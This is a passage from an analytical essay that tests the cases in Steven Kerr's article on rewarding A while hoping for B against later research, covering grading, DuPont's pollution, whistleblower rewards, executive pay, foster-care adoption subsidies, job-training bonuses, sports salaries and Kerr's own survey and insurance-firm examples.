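The clearest evidence of how far grades can diverge from learning comes from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Scott Carrell and James West (2010) used records of more than 10,000 students there to compare how well a professor's students did in that professor's introductory course with how well they did later in more advanced courses that built on it. Some professors, who were less experienced on average, raised grades in their own course, but their students did worse in the later courses. Students of the more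 experienced professors tended to do worse in the introductory course and better in the later ones. Students gave better evaluations to the professors who raised their immediate grades.

This is probably the best evidence for any of Kerr's university cases. Random assignment rules out the explanation that better students chose certain teachers, and the later courses provide a separate measure of B. It also shows that a university that rewards professors for student evaluations may be rewarding high grades at the expense of knowledge. A dean who responded to Kerr's point about the neglect of teaching with a bonus for high evaluations would create another case of the same folly.

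Strict grading does hurt teachers. Wellesley College, an American women's college, told departments in 2004 to keep average grades in many courses at or below a B+. Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana (2014) compared departments that had to lower their grades with departments that were already below the limit. The affected departments lost enrollments and majors, and students gave their professors lower ratings. A professor acting alone therefore has a strong incentive to grade generously.

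Grades have risen. Stuart Rojstaczer and Christopher Healy (2012), who collected records from a wide range of American colleges, found that A's made up 43 percent of letter grades, 28 percentage points more than in 1960. A report from Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education in October 2025 put the share of A's there at more than 60 percent, compared with about a quarter two decades earlier. Neither figure proves that students learn less than they used to. But employers learn less about a student from a grade that most students get, which weakens the reward for learning more than other students.

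The evidence on cheating is thinner. Philip Newton (2018) reviewed surveys going back to 1978 in which students reported whether they had paid someone else to do their work. On average, about 3.5 percent said they had across the whole period, but nearly 16 percent did in samples from 2014 onward. The students who answer such surveys may not be typical, and the surveys don't isolate the reward for grades as the cause. Students have faced that reward for generations, so the rise, if it is real, probably owes more to the ease of buying an essay online.

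In 1995, Kerr added the case of Andy Hansen, a student whose parents sued his teacher over a C in math. Kerr presents the case as proof that the threat of lawsuits encourages teachers to give high grades that students haven't earned. The father offered to settle for a B, but the C still stood after six appeals within the school district and a year in court. By then, the parents had spent $4,000 and the district $8,500.

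## Do his cases from business, public agencies and sport hold up?

Most of the rewards in Kerr's remaining cases are monetary, such as fines, bonuses, subsidies and salaries. This makes it easier to check whether they favor A over B, and researchers have had better data on how people respond to them.

### Pollution

The 1975 article gives the president of an imaginary XYZ Corporation a choice. He can spend $11 million on equipment that will stop the plant from poisoning fish in the river, or he can break the law and do nothing. If he does nothing, he has a one in ten chance of getting caught, and the company would then pay a $1 million fine and have to buy the equipment anyway. The public hopes for a clean river (B), but the penalties make it cheaper to pollute (A):

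expected cost of breaking the law = 0.1 × ($1 million + $11 million) = $1.2 million

Obeying the law costs $11 million, about nine times the expected cost of breaking it. The two costs would be equal if the fine were $99 million, because 0.1 × ($99 million + $11 million) = $11 million. If the fine stayed at $1 million, the chance of getting caught would have to rise to 92 percent. The case fits even Kerr's strict definition, since the public wants the pollution to stop and a company gains nothing by stopping it.

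XYZ's numbers are invented, but Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, did the same calculation for a real company, DuPont. For six decades DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air, soil and water around its West Virginia plant. Lawsuits later forced it to hand over thousands of internal documents, which show much of what its managers knew and what the alternatives would have cost.

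In May 1984, after company tests found PFOA in the local drinking water, DuPont's managers met to discuss whether to stop using the chemical, cut its emissions, or carry on as before. They carried on, and production more than doubled. According to a memo from the meeting, an incinerator to destroy the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales convert to a single sum of $18.8 million in 1984. They put the harm from the pollution at $369 million or more, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest, so the benefit to society of building the incinerator would have far exceeded its cost.

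It was less obviously a bargain for DuPont. The company eventually paid more than $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8 percent interest rate that Shapira and Zingales use, $100 million set aside in 1984 would have covered all the payments. Only about $31 million of that would have been needed for the largest, a $670 million settlement in 2017.

| | XYZ | DuPont, in 1984 values |
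|---|---|---|
| Cost of controlling the pollution | $11 million | $18.8 million |
| Cost of getting caught | $12 million | about $100 million |
| Chance of getting caught at which the two are equal | 92% | 19% |

DuPont faced far heavier penalties than XYZ, but polluting may still have been profitable because the penalties came so late. Kerr's calculation doesn't account for delays in punishment. At DuPont's interest rate, if XYZ expected to be caught 20 years later, the fine would have to be about $700 million rather than $99 million.

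The 19 percent slightly favors DuPont because it is based on $18.8 million, roughly what an incinerator would cost if the company ran it forever. If the incinerator had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, the cost would have been about $15 million and the break-even chance about 15 percent.

Shapira and Zingales admit they can't know what chance of getting caught DuPont's managers saw in 1984, but they think it was well below 19 percent, because DuPont was caught only through a run of unlikely events. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against it. Company lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked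 the chemical to specific diseases. If each event had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because almost any event looks improbable once we list every step that led to it. DuPont's managers had to worry about being caught by any route, and another lawyer, a regulator or an angry employee might have exposed the company. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) briefly offered companies reduced penalties for reporting chemical risks they had kept to themselves. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Many companies had evidently been withholding this information without being caught.

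The documents also don't show that anyone at the 1984 meeting made this calculation. The memo records a consensus that PFOA was no health hazard at low levels of exposure, so some of the managers may have thought the company was doing little it could be caught for. DuPont's choice also differed from XYZ's in an important way, because the 1976 federal law on toxic chemicals largely exempted those already in use, which let DuPont release PFOA without breaking it. The EPA penalized the company for failing to report what it knew.

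We can't infer how most companies behave from one. The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although inspections were infrequent and fines were small. By Kerr's arithmetic, they should have ignored the rules. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied pulp and paper mills and found that when a state fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. So firms do respond to penalties, as Kerr assumed, but fines much smaller than $99 million seem to be enough. How well firms comply is disputed, though. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the EPA, argues that serious violations are common.

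### Whistleblowers

If the main problem is that polluters rarely get caught, raising the fine may not help much, and it gives a company more reason to hide what it knows. Shapira and Zingales therefore want to reward insiders for coming forward, as the False Claims Act already does for fraud against the American government. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

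In 1995, Kerr called the government's payments to employees who report fraud an "incredibly incompetent reward system". The government hopes that employees will report fraud promptly (B), but pays them up to 30 percent of an amount that grows as long as the fraud continues. An employee who knows of a fraud therefore gains by waiting (A), or even by helping it along.

Kerr understated how much a whistleblower can collect. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovers if the government joins the lawsuit, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. The government can recover three times its loss, so a whistleblower could in principle collect 90 percent of the amount of the fraud.

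But Kerr overlooked a rule that had been in the Act since 1986. Once somebody has sued, nobody else can bring a related suit based on the same facts. An employee who waits may lose the whole reward to a colleague. Suppose the fraud grows by the same amount each year and has been running for *n* years, and *p* is the chance that somebody else will report it within the next year. Waiting another year pays only if

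(1 − *p*) × (*n* + 1) > *n*, which simplifies to *p* < 1 / (*n* + 1)

After one year, the employee gains by waiting if the chance that somebody else will come forward is below 50 percent. After four years, a 20 percent chance is enough to make waiting a mistake. The rule therefore works well against a billing scheme that a whole department knows about, but it does little about a fraud that only one bookkeeper has noticed, and Kerr's objection has some merit there. Even the bookkeeper eventually stops gaining by waiting, because suits must usually begin within six years of a violation. After that, each further year she waits adds a new year of fraud to her claim and removes an old one.

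The Act is less strict with accomplices. A court can reduce the share of a whistleblower who "planned and initiated" the fraud, and a whistleblower who is criminally convicted for taking part gets nothing. An employee who went along with a colleague's scheme but was never convicted can still collect. In 1996, a year after Kerr's update, the Department of Justice issued guidelines that treat both taking part and substantial delay as reasons to pay less. But when the government has joined the case, the guidelines normally affect only where the award falls between 15 and 25 percent of the recovery. A whistleblower who doubles the recovery by waiting would receive more even if her share fell from 25 to 15 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission's newer reward program also lets the agency pay less to people who delay unreasonably.

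It is hard to tell whether employees wait so that they will be paid more, because we can't easily find out when they first knew. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the Act. Most of the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Few named money as their motive, though successful whistleblowers would probably play down money in any case. Their accounts do suggest a more ordinary reason for delay, which is that employees complain to their managers before they call a lawyer.

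There is better evidence that the rewards lead people to report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 41 percent of those in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the Act often applies, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain if the main effect of the rewards is to keep people quiet. On balance, Kerr identified a real flaw in the system but exaggerated it, because without a reward the bookkeeper might never report the fraud.

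### Quarterly earnings

In his table of business follies, Kerr says companies hope for long-term growth and "environmental responsibility" (B) but reward quarterly earnings (A). A manager can raise earnings now and reduce growth later by cutting research, advertising or maintenance, because their costs appear in the accounts before their benefits do.

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and about 80 percent said they would cut such spending to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project to meet one, even at a small cost to the company's value. Their answers were hypothetical, though, and they may have had trivial cuts in mind.

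Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen (2017) studied how executives behave around the dates when they become free to sell shares they received as pay. An executive who is about to sell cares more than usual about the current share price. Boards usually set these dates years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to coincide with a shortage of good projects. The researchers found that spending on research and equipment grew more slowly when the chief executive was about to become free to sell more shares.

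Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner (2020) studied an accounting change that took effect in 2005. It would have made companies count existing stock options as an expense, and many avoided this by letting executives cash in their options early. Those companies then invested less. Since they acted for accounting reasons, this is fairly good evidence that a shorter time horizon causes executives to cut investment.

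Changing the reward also seems to help. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) compared companies whose shareholders narrowly passed a proposal to tie executive pay to long-term results with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected one. Whether a proposal gets 51 or 49 percent of the vote is close to chance, so the two groups should have been much alike beforehand. Companies where the proposal passed became more valuable, and later more profitable and innovative.

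This evidence doesn't show how much the American economy has suffered, and some of the investment that executives cut may have been wasteful. Steven Kaplan (2018) notes that critics have been warning about short-sighted companies since around 1980. If they had been right, he argues, the neglected investment should have hurt profits by now, but American corporate profits have been high. This is consistent with the studies above, because each measures a difference between companies that could be real but small. Kerr's case holds up as a description of what executives do but is weaker as an account of what is wrong with American business.

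The DuPont case also shows a problem with how Kerr's table pairs growth and the environment, as if quarterly earnings threatened both equally. In 1984 DuPont had a bonus plan tied to the company's earnings, and its executives held options on about 1.5 million shares, which is consistent with managers focusing only on the share price. But in Shapira and Zingales's calculation, even managers who cared about shareholders over the next three decades might rationally have polluted. A longer horizon would make a company spend more on research, but not necessarily on protecting a river that belongs to other people.

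### Training programs

Kerr observes that companies seldom check whether a new training or management program was worth the money. Top managers may hope for a proper evaluation (B), but the people who would carry it out are usually the ones who bought the program, and they have little to gain from learning that it failed. They and the consultants who sold it collect favorable anecdotes instead (A). The reward is mostly the absence of a penalty, since nobody loses a job for skipping an evaluation.

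Companies do evaluate training, mostly by asking people whether they liked it. In a 2016 survey by the Association for Talent Development, a trade body for corporate trainers, nearly nine in ten organizations collected participants' reactions to at least some programs, while about a third measured effects on the business. George Alliger and colleagues (1997) combined many studies and found practically no correlation between how much people enjoyed a course and how much they learned.

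The buyer of a workplace program might fear a better evaluation method because it could show that the program doesn't save money. Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif (2019) randomly offered a wellness program to some of nearly 5,000 employees at the University of Illinois. When they compared employees who took part with those who did not, the program appeared to cut medical spending, as earlier studies had reported. But healthier employees had been more likely to sign up, and the savings disappeared when the researchers compared everyone offered the program with everyone not offered it. A personnel manager who wanted good news would have had a reason to stop after the first comparison, and could have done so without dishonesty.

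However, a strict evaluation can also show that a program works. Achyuta Adhvaryu, Namrata Kala and Anant Nyshadham ran a randomized trial of training in communication and other soft skills at Indian garment factories, and estimated that the employer had earned back its costs several times over within months of the program's end. A manager who believed in her program would want a result like that, so self-interest alone can't explain why good evaluations are rare. Random assignment is also inconvenient, a small company has too few employees for a clear answer, and many managers don't know how to do it. No study seems to separate these explanations from Kerr's.

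### Orphanages and adoption

Orphanages are supposed to place children in good homes (B). In the 1975 article, Kerr notes that the director's budget, staff and standing often depend on how many children live there, so the director gains by keeping them (A). He suggests this helps explain why orphanages had so many rules about who could adopt. He doesn't show that orphanages with different funding had fewer rules, and some of the rules came from the law.

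Orphanages were already rare in the United States by then, but the incentive remained. Many private agencies that supervise foster children receive a daily payment for each child and lose it when the child is adopted. In the late 1990s, Illinois changed its contracts with such agencies in the Chicago area to require each one to move a set share of its children into permanent homes every year. An agency that fell short had to look after the extra children without extra money. The number of foster children in the state fell from about 50,000 in 1997 to below 20,000 by the mid-2000s. Kerr would have predicted this outcome, although the contracts can't be credited with all of it because Illinois also began to pay relatives who became a child's legal guardians in this period.

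Foster parents face a milder version of the same incentive. *Subsidies change incentives for adoption of foster children* (2012), a news report on work by the economist Kasey Buckles, gives average monthly payments for children with "special needs", meaning those harder to place because of age, race or disability. Foster parents received $670 and adoptive parents $571, so a couple who adopted their foster child would lose about $1,200 a year on average. Foster parents are also the people most likely to adopt. They accounted for 42 percent of the nearly 43,400 adoptions from foster care in fiscal year 2025 (Stoltzfus, 2026, *Federal Role in Adoption and Congressional Acts in Support of Permanency*).

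Buckles, in *Adoption Subsidies and Placement Outcomes for Children in Foster Care*, used national records from 2000 to 2006 to study how the subsidies affect adoption. In some states a child qualifies at a certain age, which gives families a reason to wait, and she concluded that the program may be delaying some adoptions. But she estimated that the subsidies made a child only about 3 percent more likely to be adopted at all, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most families seem to care less about the money than about keeping the child.

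Congress has also tried rewarding B directly. Since 1998, the federal government has paid states a bonus, at first $4,000, for each adoption from foster care above a baseline number. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* reports that the number of children in foster care fell by 29 percent between 1999 and 2012, largely because more of them were adopted, and sooner. But the 1997 law that created the bonus also required states to move faster to end the rights of parents whose children had been in care for a long time, so either change could have produced the increase in adoptions. In a 2001 survey, state officials told consultants that the bonus had not changed what they did.

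Later changes to the bonus provide a cleaner test. In 2003 Congress added $4,000 for each adoption of a child aged nine or older above the baseline, and in 2008 doubled the amount to $8,000. Brehm (2018), in *The Effects of Federal Adoption Incentive Awards for Older Children*, compared older children with younger ones before and after each change. She found no robust evidence that the bonus made older children more likely to be adopted, or that states shifted the timing of adoptions to collect it.

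The size of the bonus may explain this. Richard Barth and colleagues (2006) estimated that each adoption saves the government about $143,000 compared with keeping the child in long-term foster care. If a state's share of those savings didn't already motivate it, another $8,000 was unlikely to. The officials who receive the bonus also can't produce a family that wants to adopt a twelve-year-old. In expectancy theory's terms, the reward was small and more effort was unlikely to succeed.

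Families responded much more strongly to a tax credit. They could receive the full credit, up to $13,360 per child, even if they owed less than that in tax, but only for adoptions completed by the end of 2011. Brehm (2021), in *Taxes and Adoptions from Foster Care*, estimates that this deadline produced about 2,400 additional adoptions in December 2011, an increase of 44 percent. At least a quarter of them, and possibly all, were adoptions that families brought forward by up to six months, though this still gave the children permanent homes a little sooner.

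In 2005 GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that the department in charge of the federal programs collect better data on them and improve its evaluations, a need Kerr would also have recognized. The department did not explicitly agree or disagree.

### Job counselors

Kerr pairs the orphanages, whose directors gain by never placing a child, with state agencies whose counselors gain by placing the same client over and over. These agencies help disabled people find work and hope to place them in suitable, lasting jobs (B). According to Kerr, they rewarded counselors for each client who stayed in any job for 60 days (A), so counselors put people in jobs that didn't suit them, waited two months and then placed them again. Counselors also competed for the clients who were easiest to place.

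The best evidence comes from a larger program with similar rewards. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, local training centers for poor workers earned bonuses that depended partly on how many trainees had a job when they left the program. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found that centers manipulated trainees' official departure dates. They could record a trainee's departure as soon as she found work and delay recording it for someone still unemployed. Courty and Marschke estimated that this reduced the program's benefit to trainees.

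James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002) found that the short-term results that earned training centers bonuses mostly didn't correlate with lasting gains from training. A trainee who quickly finds a job might have found one anyway, so a center can score well without helping anybody much.

The quality of the job matters too, as Kerr suspected. David Autor and Susan Houseman (2010) studied a welfare-to-work program in Detroit that assigned people to contractors in rotation. Some contractors placed many more people with temporary-help agencies than others. The study found that placement in a regular job raised people's earnings over the next two years or so, while placement in a temporary one did not. A reward that counts every placement equally therefore also rewards placements that don't raise earnings.

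The evidence on choosing easy clients supports Kerr less well. Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber (1996) studied admissions at a training center in Corpus Christi, Texas, where the bonuses should have led caseworkers to favor applicants with good prospects. The caseworkers tended to favor the most disadvantaged applicants instead, apparently because they wanted to help them. The study covers only one center, and its bonuses went to the organization rather than to individual caseworkers, so Kerr's counselors may have felt more pressure. But these caseworkers look like his patriotic soldiers, who did B although the reward system favored A.

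The government has since changed the measure. Federal rules now require a disabled client to hold a job for at least 90 days before the agency counts the case as a success. Under a 2014 law, the government also judges agencies by whether clients are working about six months and a year after they leave the program. A poor placement can still count as a success if the client stays in the job long enough.

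### Sport

Coaches say they want teamwork (B), but teams reward individual performance (A). In Kerr's examples, a college basketball player who passes instead of shooting is less likely to be drafted by a professional team, and a baseball player who hits to right field to move his teammates along the bases gets a smaller raise.

Uhlmann and Barnes (2014), in *Selfish Play Increases during High-Stakes NBA Games*, tested the basketball case with statistics from the National Basketball Association. They related the new pay of 131 players who signed contracts after the 2003–04 and 2004–05 seasons to their previous pay, playing time and performance on court. Each additional basket was associated with about $22,000 more in salary, and each assist, a pass that leads directly to a teammate's basket, with about $6,000 less. Over an 82-game season, one more basket per game would add $1.8 million to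 a player's salary, and one more assist per game would reduce it by about $500,000.

The first of these results is solid, but the second misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .08). A further analysis suggests that assists lowered pay because players who passed more scored less, not because teams disliked passing itself. If so, a player who passes loses money only because he gives up a shot, as Kerr claimed.

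The researchers also asked whether players respond. In the playoffs, when a win matters most to the team and more people are watching each player, teams made 0.54 assists per basket, compared with 0.59 in the regular season. The drop is larger than it looks because this ratio varies little between teams. Playoff teams with 0.05 more assists per basket also won about three-quarters of a game more.

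Uhlmann and Barnes attribute the playoff drop in assists per basket to selfishness, but defenders could also have caused it. Playoff opponents are better, try harder, and spend days preparing for one team's favorite passes. When they block those passes, players have to score without an assist. The researchers argue that counting assists per basket accounts for tougher defense, but it only accounts for defense that reduces assisted and unassisted baskets by the same proportion. Their explanation would have been more convincing if they had shown a larger drop among players with expiring contracts, who had the most to gain from scoring.

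Players also have a reason to care about winning, since *An empirical link between motivation gain and NBA statistics* notes that it brings them prize money or a raise. The paper found that the best players tried harder on teams where they could expect less from their teammates, which counts against the idea that they simply look after themselves. But this doesn't show whether they passed, since a star who doubts his teammates may well shoot.

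The owners also may not want teamwork (B) more than scoring (A). Uhlmann and Barnes note that a team has to sell tickets as well as win games, and that fans like to watch people score. An owner who pays for scoring may be getting what he wants, whatever his coach says about teamwork. On that view, the folly is the coach's, since he hopes for passing but doesn't set the salaries.

Kerr's baseball example has held up less well, because analysts have since worked out what advancing a runner is worth. With a runner on second base and nobody out, a major league team has scored about 1.1 runs on average in the rest of the inning. If the batter makes an out but moves the runner to third, the average falls to about 0.95. That is better than making an out and leaving the runner on second, but it still lowers the number of runs his team can expect. A team should usually prefer a batter who is trying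 to get on base himself, except when a single run will decide the game.

Baseball did have such a folly, but Kerr chose the wrong skill to illustrate it. Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer (2006) found that until about 2004, teams paid far too little for the ability to reach base, given how much it helped them win. That ability includes drawing walks, which the official statistics had recorded all along. Pay rose to match the skill's value soon after the book *Moneyball* described how the Oakland Athletics had been buying underpaid players who had it.

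## What did Kerr find in two companies, and what did he change in 1995?

Later researchers could check most of Kerr's cases because the facts were public. Two others come from companies he did not name, a manufacturer in the Midwest and an insurance firm in the East, and we have little besides his own account of them. The manufacturer's figures are the only data in the article that he collected himself, and he added them late.

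In the postscript to the 1995 version, Kerr recalls that the Eastern Academy of Management, a regional association of management scholars, rejected the paper for its conference. The reviewers at the *Academy of Management Journal* accepted that the subject was relevant, but the tone disturbed them, and they doubted that it suited an academic audience. After the editor broke their tie, Kerr agreed to add "a bit of the great academic cure-all, data", and a copy editor toned down his prose. Kerr tells this story for laughs, twenty years later, but it explains why an article that otherwise relies on anecdotes includes a table of percentages.

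### The manufacturer

Managers at the industrial goods manufacturer had worried for some time about how employees behaved. Kerr interviewed many employees and gave a questionnaire to everyone at work on the day he visited their plant or office in the United States or Canada. He ran each session himself, asked for no names and let nobody from the company handle the forms, so employees had good reason to believe his promise of anonymity.

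Part of the questionnaire was a modified version of the existing Expect Approval scale. For each action described, employees rated how much approval or disapproval a person could expect for doing it, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval). Kerr counted answers of 1 to 3 as disapproval, 4 as neutral, and 5 to 7 as approval. His table gives the answers on six actions in two divisions, which he called A and B (unrelated to the A and B of his title). He also split the employees by job level, from 1 (lowest) to 9 and above.

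Each cell below shows the percentage who expected approval, then the percentage who expected disapproval. The table leaves out levels 5 to 8, whose answers mostly fell in between.

| Action | Division A, levels 1–4 | Division A, level 9 and above | Division B, levels 1–4 | Division B, level 9 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting very easy goals and meeting them | 35 / 35 | 6 / 70 | 16 / 58 | 20 / 80 |
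| Setting very hard goals and narrowly missing them | 25 / 47 | 70 / 24 | 29 / 48 | 70 / 30 |
| Making a risky decision on the best information, which turns out wrong | 14 / 61 | 30 / 41 | 16 / 58 | 30 / 50 |
| Being a "yes man" | 37 / 46 | 0 / 88 | 19 / 53 | 10 / 80 |
| Always going along with the majority | 35 / 40 | 18 / 70 | 16 / 61 | 10 / 80 |
| Staying on everyone's good side | 37 / 45 | 30 / 64 | 23 / 54 | 10 / 80 |

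Managers in Division A hoped for boldness and independence (B), and had complained that people at the lower levels played safe and flattered their bosses (A). Kerr points out that many of those people thought this behavior would win approval. At the lowest levels, 35 percent expected approval for setting very easy goals and meeting them, compared with 6 percent at level 9 and above. For being a "yes man", the figures were 37 percent and 0 percent. Kerr concluded that the reward system clearly encouraged what top management wanted only at level 9 and above.

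The two items about goals are his best evidence, because employees do choose between easy and hard goals. At the lowest levels of Division A, people were as likely to expect approval as disapproval for meeting an easy goal, but nearly twice as many expected disapproval as approval for narrowly missing a hard one. An employee there who doubted she could reach a hard goal was safer with an easy one. Senior people in the same division expected a near miss on a hard goal to be received far better than success at an easy one. The lowest levels of Division B did too, though by a smaller margin. This suggests that the problem was confined to the junior ranks of Division A.

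The three items about conformity support Kerr's argument less well. On all three, more of the low-level staff in Division A expected disapproval than approval, so it is hard to say that the company rewarded behavior such as flattery.

Kerr could reply that flattery doesn't have to please every boss. Suppose a third of the supervisors in Division A liked their staff to agree with them. Their staff would expect approval for agreeing, everyone else would expect disapproval, and both groups would be right. Senior managers would then see enough flattery to complain about it. Kerr's table can't show whether this happened, because it pools people who worked for different bosses. It also has no item about contradicting the boss, so it can't identify employees who expect mild disapproval for agreeing but still agree because they expect strong disapproval for arguing.

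On the item about risk, more people in every group, including the most senior, expected disapproval than approval for a well-informed risk that failed. If top management wanted people to take sensible risks, this result is hard to reconcile with Kerr's conclusion that the reward system worked at level 9 and above.

Only 17 people in Division A and 10 in Division B were at level 9 and above, so the 6 percent in Division A who expected approval for easy goals was one person. Still, the gap between junior and senior staff in Division A is probably real. If both groups had held the same views, chance would produce a gap as wide as the one on the "yes man" item less than one time in a hundred. The difference between the lowest levels of the two divisions on that item, 37 percent against 19, is less certain, because chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in twenty.

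A more serious weakness is that the survey measured only what employees expected. Nobody recorded whether the people who expected approval for flattery flattered more, or whether flattery benefited them. Kerr took the large differences between groups as a sign that employees were not just giving the respectable answer. But senior people may have been more careful about their answers than junior ones, since someone promoted to level 9 has an obvious reason to deny that yes men do well.

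Later research suggests that the junior staff were right. Chad Higgins, Timothy Judge and Gerald Ferris (2003) combined many studies of how employees try to influence others. They found that people who used ingratiation, which includes flattery and agreeing with the boss, tended to do better at work. Managers can reward flattery and still sincerely say they dislike it, because it works best on people who don't recognize it. Kerr wondered whether the manufacturer's managers disliked flattery as much as they claimed.

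### The insurance firm: overpaying claims

The insurance firm's health claims division wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately (B). To measure accuracy, it counted the checks that policyholders sent back and the letters of complaint they wrote. This count caught underpayments but missed most overpayments, because people who receive too much money usually keep quiet.

Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had, and the firm paid different amounts for each. Suppose one operation pays $300 and the other $500, and each is equally likely. A clerk who always pays $300 underpays half of the patients and will hear from many of them. A clerk who always pays $500 hears from almost nobody, but overpays by an average of $100 per claim. She could write to the doctor, but the firm also tracked the share of claims it paid within two days, and waiting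 for an answer would hurt that figure. Paying the larger sum was the best choice for both avoiding complaints and paying quickly. New clerks in more than one section soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

The firm could have fixed the measure by rechecking a random sample of paid claims, which would have turned up both kinds of error. It is less clear whether it needed to, because Kerr gives no figure for the overpayments. If they were small, they may have cost less than writing to doctors and answering angry policyholders.

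### The insurance firm: raises and absences

The firm gave every employee an annual "merit" raise. At most two people in a section could be rated "outstanding" and receive 5 percent. Nearly everyone else was rated "above average" and received 4 percent. Employees whose negligence might have gotten them fired at many other companies received 3 percent.

On a salary of $10,000, the best clerk in the section got a raise of $500 and the worst got $300. Most clerks couldn't count on the top rating even if they worked hard, because only two people could have it. If extra effort raised a clerk's chance from 10 percent to 30 percent, a year of that effort would earn her an average of $20. Kerr slightly understates the prize, because a raise carries over into later years. A clerk who received 5 percent every year for 20 years would end up earning about 21 percent more than one who always received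 4 percent, though few clerks could expect to get the top rating every year.

Other firms had ratings and raises as flat as those at Kerr's firm. James Medoff and Katharine Abraham (1980) studied managers and professionals at two large manufacturing companies. At one, supervisors gave about 95 percent of these employees one of the top two ratings on a four-level scale.

Clerks at the insurance firm cared much more about a rule on absence. Anyone who was absent or late three times within six months lost her entire next raise. An outstanding clerk who came in late three times therefore got no raise, while a grossly negligent clerk who was always on time got her 3 percent. Kerr writes that the firm hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, and so got attendance.

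Kerr's own details suggest that the firm may not have got even that. It counted absences rather than days absent, so a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one. A clerk who was ill on January 10 might fall ill again on June 20. If she comes back after two days and is then late once before July 10, she has three incidents within six months and loses her raise. If she stays at home until after July 10, her January absence no longer counts, so the rule gives her a reason to take three weeks off for a two-day illness.

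The rule also counted arriving an hour late the same as missing the day, so a clerk who overslept lost nothing under it by staying home.

At some point in a long absence, sickness benefits replaced the employee's salary. This usually brought younger workers back. But for people with 20 or more years of service, the benefits were 90 percent of normal salary, tax-free. Those who normally paid more than 10 percent of their salary in tax took home more by staying away.

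*Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Timothy Gubler, Ian Larkin and Lamar Pierce, 2016) found employees gaming a reward in much this way after a prize for good attendance was offered at one of five industrial laundry plants. Some called in sick to stay eligible when they would otherwise have arrived late. Workers who had been punctual all along became less productive after the prize began, so rewarding attendance seems to have reduced performance as well as failing to encourage it.

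### Did the weak raises help or hurt?

Kerr's 1975 and 1995 versions differ on how the raises affected overpayment. In 1975 he wrote that overpayment would have been worse if other parts of the reward system had not partly neutralized the problem. Clerks cared so little about the extra 1 percent that they tended to ignore the norm of paying out. In 1995 he wrote that the raises made the situation "even worse", yet the passage still ends with clerks ignoring the norm. He changed only one of his supporting reasons. In 1975 he noted that insurance firms seldom paid much of a raise in cash, because some of it went into extra insurance for the employee. In 1995 he replaced this with the point that an error cost a clerk only 1 percent.

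The 1975 version makes more sense. If clerks overpay to keep complaints down, and complaints affect only a raise they don't care about, a small raise weakens the pressure to overpay. The 1995 claim could still be true if indifferent clerks were also careless and made more mistakes of every kind, but Kerr doesn't argue this. An indifferent clerk might also pay the larger sum because it is less trouble than dealing with a complaint.

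In the 1975 account, the firm had a bad measure of accuracy and a reward too small to make clerks chase that measure. If a manager had noticed only the small reward and raised the top merit increase to 15 percent, the clerks would have had a strong reason to overpay. The firm needed to fix the measure before it increased the reward. The 1995 wording obscures this because it presents the small raises as another factor that made overpayment worse.

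### What Kerr cut and what he added

Kerr kept his opening argument and his main cases from public life in the revision, though he shortened some of them. He cut the manufacturer's survey, the polluting XYZ Corporation, and the paired examples of orphanages and job counselors. He also cut a passage on Richard Nixon, who had declined during the 1968 campaign to explain his plans for ending the Vietnam War. Kerr had argued that the reward system made Nixon's silence rational, whether or not it was moral. Finally, he removed a paragraph that limited his claims about the causes of the folly.

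Kerr's additions in 1995 include the examiners' fees in Broward County, the lawsuit over Andy Hansen's C in math and the government's payments to whistleblowers. The first two come from newspapers. Kerr also updated the management fashion that he said companies were failing to evaluate, from "management by objectives" in 1975 to total quality management in 1995. He put his description of the insurance firm in the past tense.

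These changes suited a journal for executives, but they made the article harder to check. The survey had percentages that a reader could dispute, as did the X-ray study, and the XYZ case had a calculation. The new table of six common management follies has no evidence in it at all. Most of it isn't new either, since each of its pairs resembles something from the 1975 article:

| Companies hope for | They often reward | Closest case in 1975 |
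|---|---|---|
| Long-term growth; environmental responsibility | Quarterly earnings | The XYZ Corporation, which saved money by polluting |
| Teamwork | Individual effort | Basketball and baseball players |
| "Stretch" objectives | Meeting goals | The manufacturer's staff, who set easy goals |
| Downsizing | Adding staff, budget and Hay points | Orphanage directors, whose budget and staff grew with the number of children |
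| Total quality | Shipping on schedule, even with defects | Insurance clerks, who had to pay claims within two days |
| Candor | Good news and agreeing with the boss | The manufacturer's "yes men" |

The last column is an inference, because Kerr doesn't explain where the pairs came from. It may explain why his postscript describes the table of survey results as "condensed and summarized in this update", although no survey figures appear there. He may have meant the pairs about stretch objectives and candor, which are all that remains of the table. If so, the 1995 version takes an opinion held by about a third of the junior staff in one division and presents it as a general truth about companies.

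### From three remedies to one

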